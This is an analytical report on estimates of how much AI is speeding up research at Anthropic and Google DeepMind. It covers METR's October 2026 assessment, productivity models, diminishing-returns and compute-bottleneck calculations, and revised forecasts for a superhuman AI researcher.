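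The survey is most useful for interpreting Anthropic's internal poll, in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. METR suspects that respondents to such polls include tasks they took on only because AI had made them easy. Anthropic tried to exclude those tasks in its question, but respondents may have counted them anyway. If Anthropic's staff overstate their gains as outsiders seem to, their real gain could be closer to twofold than fourfold.

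### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers without relying on anyone's opinion. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the assumptions are explicit enough to test.

Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research output equals (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β). β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half, doubling both kinds of work doubles output, while doubling only the code multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4. With the same β, eight times as much code and no change in other work, researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

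Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling here, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. In Kwa's model, people can write more code to reduce the other work, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. He argues that the mix cannot be fixed at Anthropic, because if it were, researchers who allocated their time sensibly would have at most doubled their code output, however fast they could write code.

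It is hard to know how easily code can replace other work, but Kwa finds that the answer barely affects the result:

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code very fast to produce eight times as much. When it is a good replacement, they code nearly all day and need a smaller gain in speed. The two effects almost cancel out, partly because the eightfold increase happens to be close to the roughly 7.4-fold increase at which they balance best. The uplift depends much more on the share of time that people used to spend coding. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if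 it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

He converts researcher uplift into overall speed-up using a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic could say in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling while its researchers were perhaps producing more than twice as much.

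All of this assumes that the new code is as good as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate came from only ten people and had a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Some code also does work that was hardly needed. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a tool for visualising a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. He supposes that such code might be worth 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

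The table below applies his formulas to three cases. The third is only an illustration, since no one has published how much of Anthropic's code is of little use.

| Assumption about the new code | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
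| Also, half of it is worth a tenth as much | 2.4 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. AI was already writing most of the code when this growth began, and the newer models do not seem much wordier. This argument is good against wordiness but weaker against useless code, because people may write more useless code as code gets easier to produce. In a comment on Kwa's post, one reader described testing more product ideas than before, at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often.

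Important code may also gain less from AI than routine code. When Kwa allows for this, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. But he counts only AI's help with code. If AI made other work even 1.3 times as productive, his basic estimate would rise to 3.2. His best guess is about 2.5, which, by Greenblatt's formula, implies an overall speed-up of 1.7.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR measured the pace of progress directly, then asked how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan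 and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and gave it free tokens but did not pay it, and that METR is funded by donations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

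The main publishable evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice METR made in analysing them. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

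The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of the company's earlier reports, to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than the headline figure.

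### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, making the overall speed-up from AI about 1.7. This matches Kwa's best guess, which is mildly reassuring because he used lines of code and METR used benchmark scores and internal records, but both estimates are so uncertain that they could easily have agreed by chance. Cotra, who weighs compute and diminishing returns differently, infers from METR's assessment that researcher uplift may be around tenfold.

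METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests one such cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. Nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was really a change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, roughly doubling its pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

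This is the most serious challenge to METR's 80%. No one credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were too weak then, so it would be odd to need them to explain a similar change at Anthropic. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, including the compute it used, and should have been able to tell whether a late start explained the change. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot check how well METR dealt with this possibility.

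Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour, if METR is right about it, rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit. Compute could still become the main limit on research later.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. METR's finding fits the tests of AI research, in which agents did well at engineering and badly at open-ended questions. If METR's estimate is right, AI's help with engineering under human direction has been enough to nearly double a laboratory's pace.

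### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information.

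The missing evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

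According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

### A threshold at two

Whether the speed-up is slightly below or above two matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company meets it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

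In May, METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic's February risk report assessed the risks of automated research. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

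In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

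In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's tests could not give much warning because the best of them had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

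Summarizing an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible but misleading. No one can measure a laboratory's pace to within 2%, and METR's own analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether a rule set at exactly 2 takes effect will therefore depend on which analysis the company prefers, unless the company acts before its central estimate reaches 2. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

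### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI was writing most of its production code, but that its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

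AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the share of AI-written code does not show how fast either laboratory is moving. The companies' figures for human involvement do not show this either. Google DeepMind counts code changes that needed any human contribution, while Anthropic's figure, that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, counts tasks that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt.

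The indexes look more comparable, but each company measures acceleration against its own past. Suppose one laboratory's index speeds up from 10 points a year to 20 in October 2024, and another's does the same in October 2025. In October 2026, each compares the latest year with the one before. The first reports no acceleration and the second reports a doubling, though both gained 20 points that year. If nostalgebraist is right that companies benefited from reasoning models at different times, this could explain some of the contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No public figures show when Google DeepMind's index last changed pace.

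The index could also stay steady while AI contributes, if the pace would have fallen without it. METR's method also compares the current pace with the past one, so it could understate AI's contribution for both companies.

The laboratories may also really differ. Researchers who wait for chips gain less from faster coding. With Kwa's uplift of 2.8, Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, but a weight of 0.3 would give only 1.4. Staff at one company may also have better models, or may have reorganised their work around agents sooner.

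Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a more enthusiastic account. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean that AI helps build its successors.

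His remark doesn't strictly contradict the October report, since AI can account for much of a laboratory's progress without making that progress faster than before. He may also have been describing newer work. But the report is better evidence about pace, at least up to October, because it is based on an index, while the interview gives one executive's impression.

The two companies' measures differ enough to explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. METR found that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, whereas Google DeepMind gave compute as a main reason for its one above-trend result. To find out how much the laboratories themselves differ, an evaluator with access to both would have to score all their models, including unreleased ones, on the same benchmarks and against the same starting date.

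## Whether the speed-up would compound

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR estimates, the company will have better models sooner, and those models should help its researchers even more. But the easiest improvements will also run out sooner. The pace keeps rising only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### A number for diminishing returns

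Economists compare these two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and *r* is 1.2. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of total effort gives 1.2 doublings of efficiency. One doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1/1.2 doublings of effort, so the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), or about 1.78.
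2. The total grows by this factor every time efficiency doubles. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled. It does 1.78 times as much work at twice the rate, which takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.8, the work grows 2.38-fold while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, GovAI's figure for the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

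| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1 week | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress continues even when *r* is below one, but it slows down.

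The published estimates are too uncertain to show which row applies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill, gives the best-known estimates, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. According to GovAI, the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above one.

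Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. Compute was also growing rapidly, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from more chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

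The GovAI paper, whose authors include Anthropic's Clark and OpenAI's Pachocki, averages the three estimates and calculates that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. It assumes that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by about 2.6. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the standard model assumes that output at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If output exactly doubled and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

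*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI's help could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. That figure is a judgement based on a model, since no one has observed fully automated research.

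### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. This is not yet true, because people still do part of the work. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires 1.78 times as much research as the last. If research effort rises by only 50% with each doubling, the next one takes 1.78/1.5, or 1.19, times as long, so progress slows even though *r* is above one.

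AI can also take over more human tasks as it improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this separately from efficiency. In its model, better software lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot from an AI system that is no cheaper to run but can do something new.

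The formula also leaves out the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. When *r* is above one, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, after about three and a half years if *r* is 1.2. Ord shows that growth can do this only if the time per loop shrinks towards zero, which cannot happen while each successor takes months to train. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and GovAI notes that companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from the start.

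### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to test the loop as it was in September 2026. They multiplied three quantities: how much research effort improves software, how much those software improvements raise a model's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. If the product is above one, AI progress accelerates even if staff and compute don't grow.

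They set the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research had each roughly tripled every year. The second is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the speed-up to compound, the third must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

No one has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output over about the same period. That works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point, below the threshold. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was probably getting stronger.

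This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, and choosing a different published estimate can reverse it. The 9% figure is based on treating a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, the figure falls to about 5%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough.

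Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up progress in every profession, because it depends only on the skills that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in fields such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### When compute is the limit

Automation makes research labour plentiful, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Labour and compute are substitutes if one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when careful planning replaces some experiments. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. In the extreme case, a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a month gains nothing from having enough researchers to design 200.

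The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour grows but compute stays fixed. It uses a standard formula in which research output is (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *L* is labour and *K* is compute. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one with the other.

| Relation between labour and compute | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
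| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| In between (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 times | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 5.5 times | No limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar ceiling on the speed-up, about 30-fold for ρ = −0.2. A laboratory could therefore speed up greatly before compute stopped further gains. Today's evidence cannot show whether there is a limit, because at ten times the labour the speed-ups in the table for mild complements and for the case with no limit differ by only about a tenth.

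Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use companies' spending to measure the relation between compute and researchers. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes. They collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

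The two statistical models produced opposite results. The measure is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. It was 2.58 using raw compute, and −0.10 using the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest AI models that the compute could pay for. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Experiments of that size became more expensive as the AI models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper.

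The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, either result could be badly wrong.

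The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. With better software, an experiment of a fixed size needs less computing power, so a laboratory can run more of them. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, most of that saving disappears. GovAI says researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence that software has improved more at large scale than at small. Some improvements may therefore be of little use until a company has more chips.

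Compute will not stay fixed either, because revenue from better models buys more of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this additional feedback loop to be slower, since companies must build data centres and chips.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

In November, Cotra used METR's report to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. Each of the three steps in her argument raises the estimate.

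First, a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and "compute multipliers", the software advances that get more out of each chip. Compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so for overall progress to have doubled in speed, software progress must have more than doubled. If half of past progress came from software, software must be advancing three times as fast as before (½ × 3 + ½ = 2), and if two-thirds did, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

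This step is sound if METR's estimate is right. But METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused all of that acceleration, software would need to advance about 1.5 times as fast, and the numbers in the rest of the argument would be much smaller.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of labour. Advancing 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Modest changes to this assumption make little difference. The range is 3.5 to 7.4 times with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, and 4.5 to 12 times if labour and compute are mild complements, meaning that a shortage of one somewhat limits what the other can add. If they are strong complements, software could not advance three times as fast however much labour AI supplied.

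Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that the labour uplift may now be about tenfold. We can check this with the formula for *r*. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, has advanced twice as fast for the past six months, and *r* is 1.2. The required uplift then rises from 4 to 10, which matches her figure. But if software has advanced three times as fast, the required uplift rises from 9 to about 56. Ten is therefore a reasonable guess at the lower end of the range, but this method can't give a precise figure.

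Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which agrees with her estimate, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa's best guess, based on lines of code, was only 2.5-fold. Much of the difference comes from how they convert labour into progress. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula directly to the overall pace, while Cotra also accounts for diminishing returns and for the part of progress that comes from training compute.

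Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, as her own figures suggest, then doubling it again would take a hundred times the original labour by the same relation. AI might provide that, since better models can take over more tasks and run in larger numbers. Still, a large uplift today is not in itself evidence that the next doubling will be easy.

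### Measured and assumed inputs

The pace of Anthropic's internal index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). This is the best-measured input, and the inputs that determine whether progress compounds are much less certain.

| Input | Best public figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Anthropic's pace | 1.9 times (1.1 to 2.9 in other analyses) | Measured on internal benchmarks |
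| Share of that increase due to AI | About 80% | METR's guess |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3 to 10 times | Estimated, with little data on models since 2024 |
| Yearly growth in staff at AI companies | 2 to 3 times | Estimated from total headcount |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | None | No public data |
| Weight of labour compared with compute | About one half | Assumed |
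| *r* after full automation | 1.2 to 1.9 | Extrapolated from human research |

Companies could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, but not how large the share became. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues also propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to measure how well one replaces the other.

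### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

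The change was sudden. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance at the time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speed-up the group infers from METR's report.

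The November update uses several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | Late 2027 |
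| Extending staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed to predict the present. The group keeps only the runs that match METR's figure, which selects cases where AI improves unusually quickly. That is reasonable if AI caused the acceleration, but misleading if much of it came from a one-off gain, such as one from starting large-scale reinforcement learning late. When the group also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues say they have not found a firm explanation for the model's error.

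Some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* in November.

Slower forecasts should be taken seriously because the fast ones need the loop to get stronger soon. Less than two months before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation put the loop below the threshold. In an August 2025 survey they cite, the median estimate of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events). Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it once rarely completed, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields.

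Recent experience favours faster forecasts, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, and experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. This is a good reason to distrust the low odds from 2025, but Todd scored only forecasts of AI's abilities. Forecasters could have underestimated those and still be right that each speed-up will be harder to achieve than the last.
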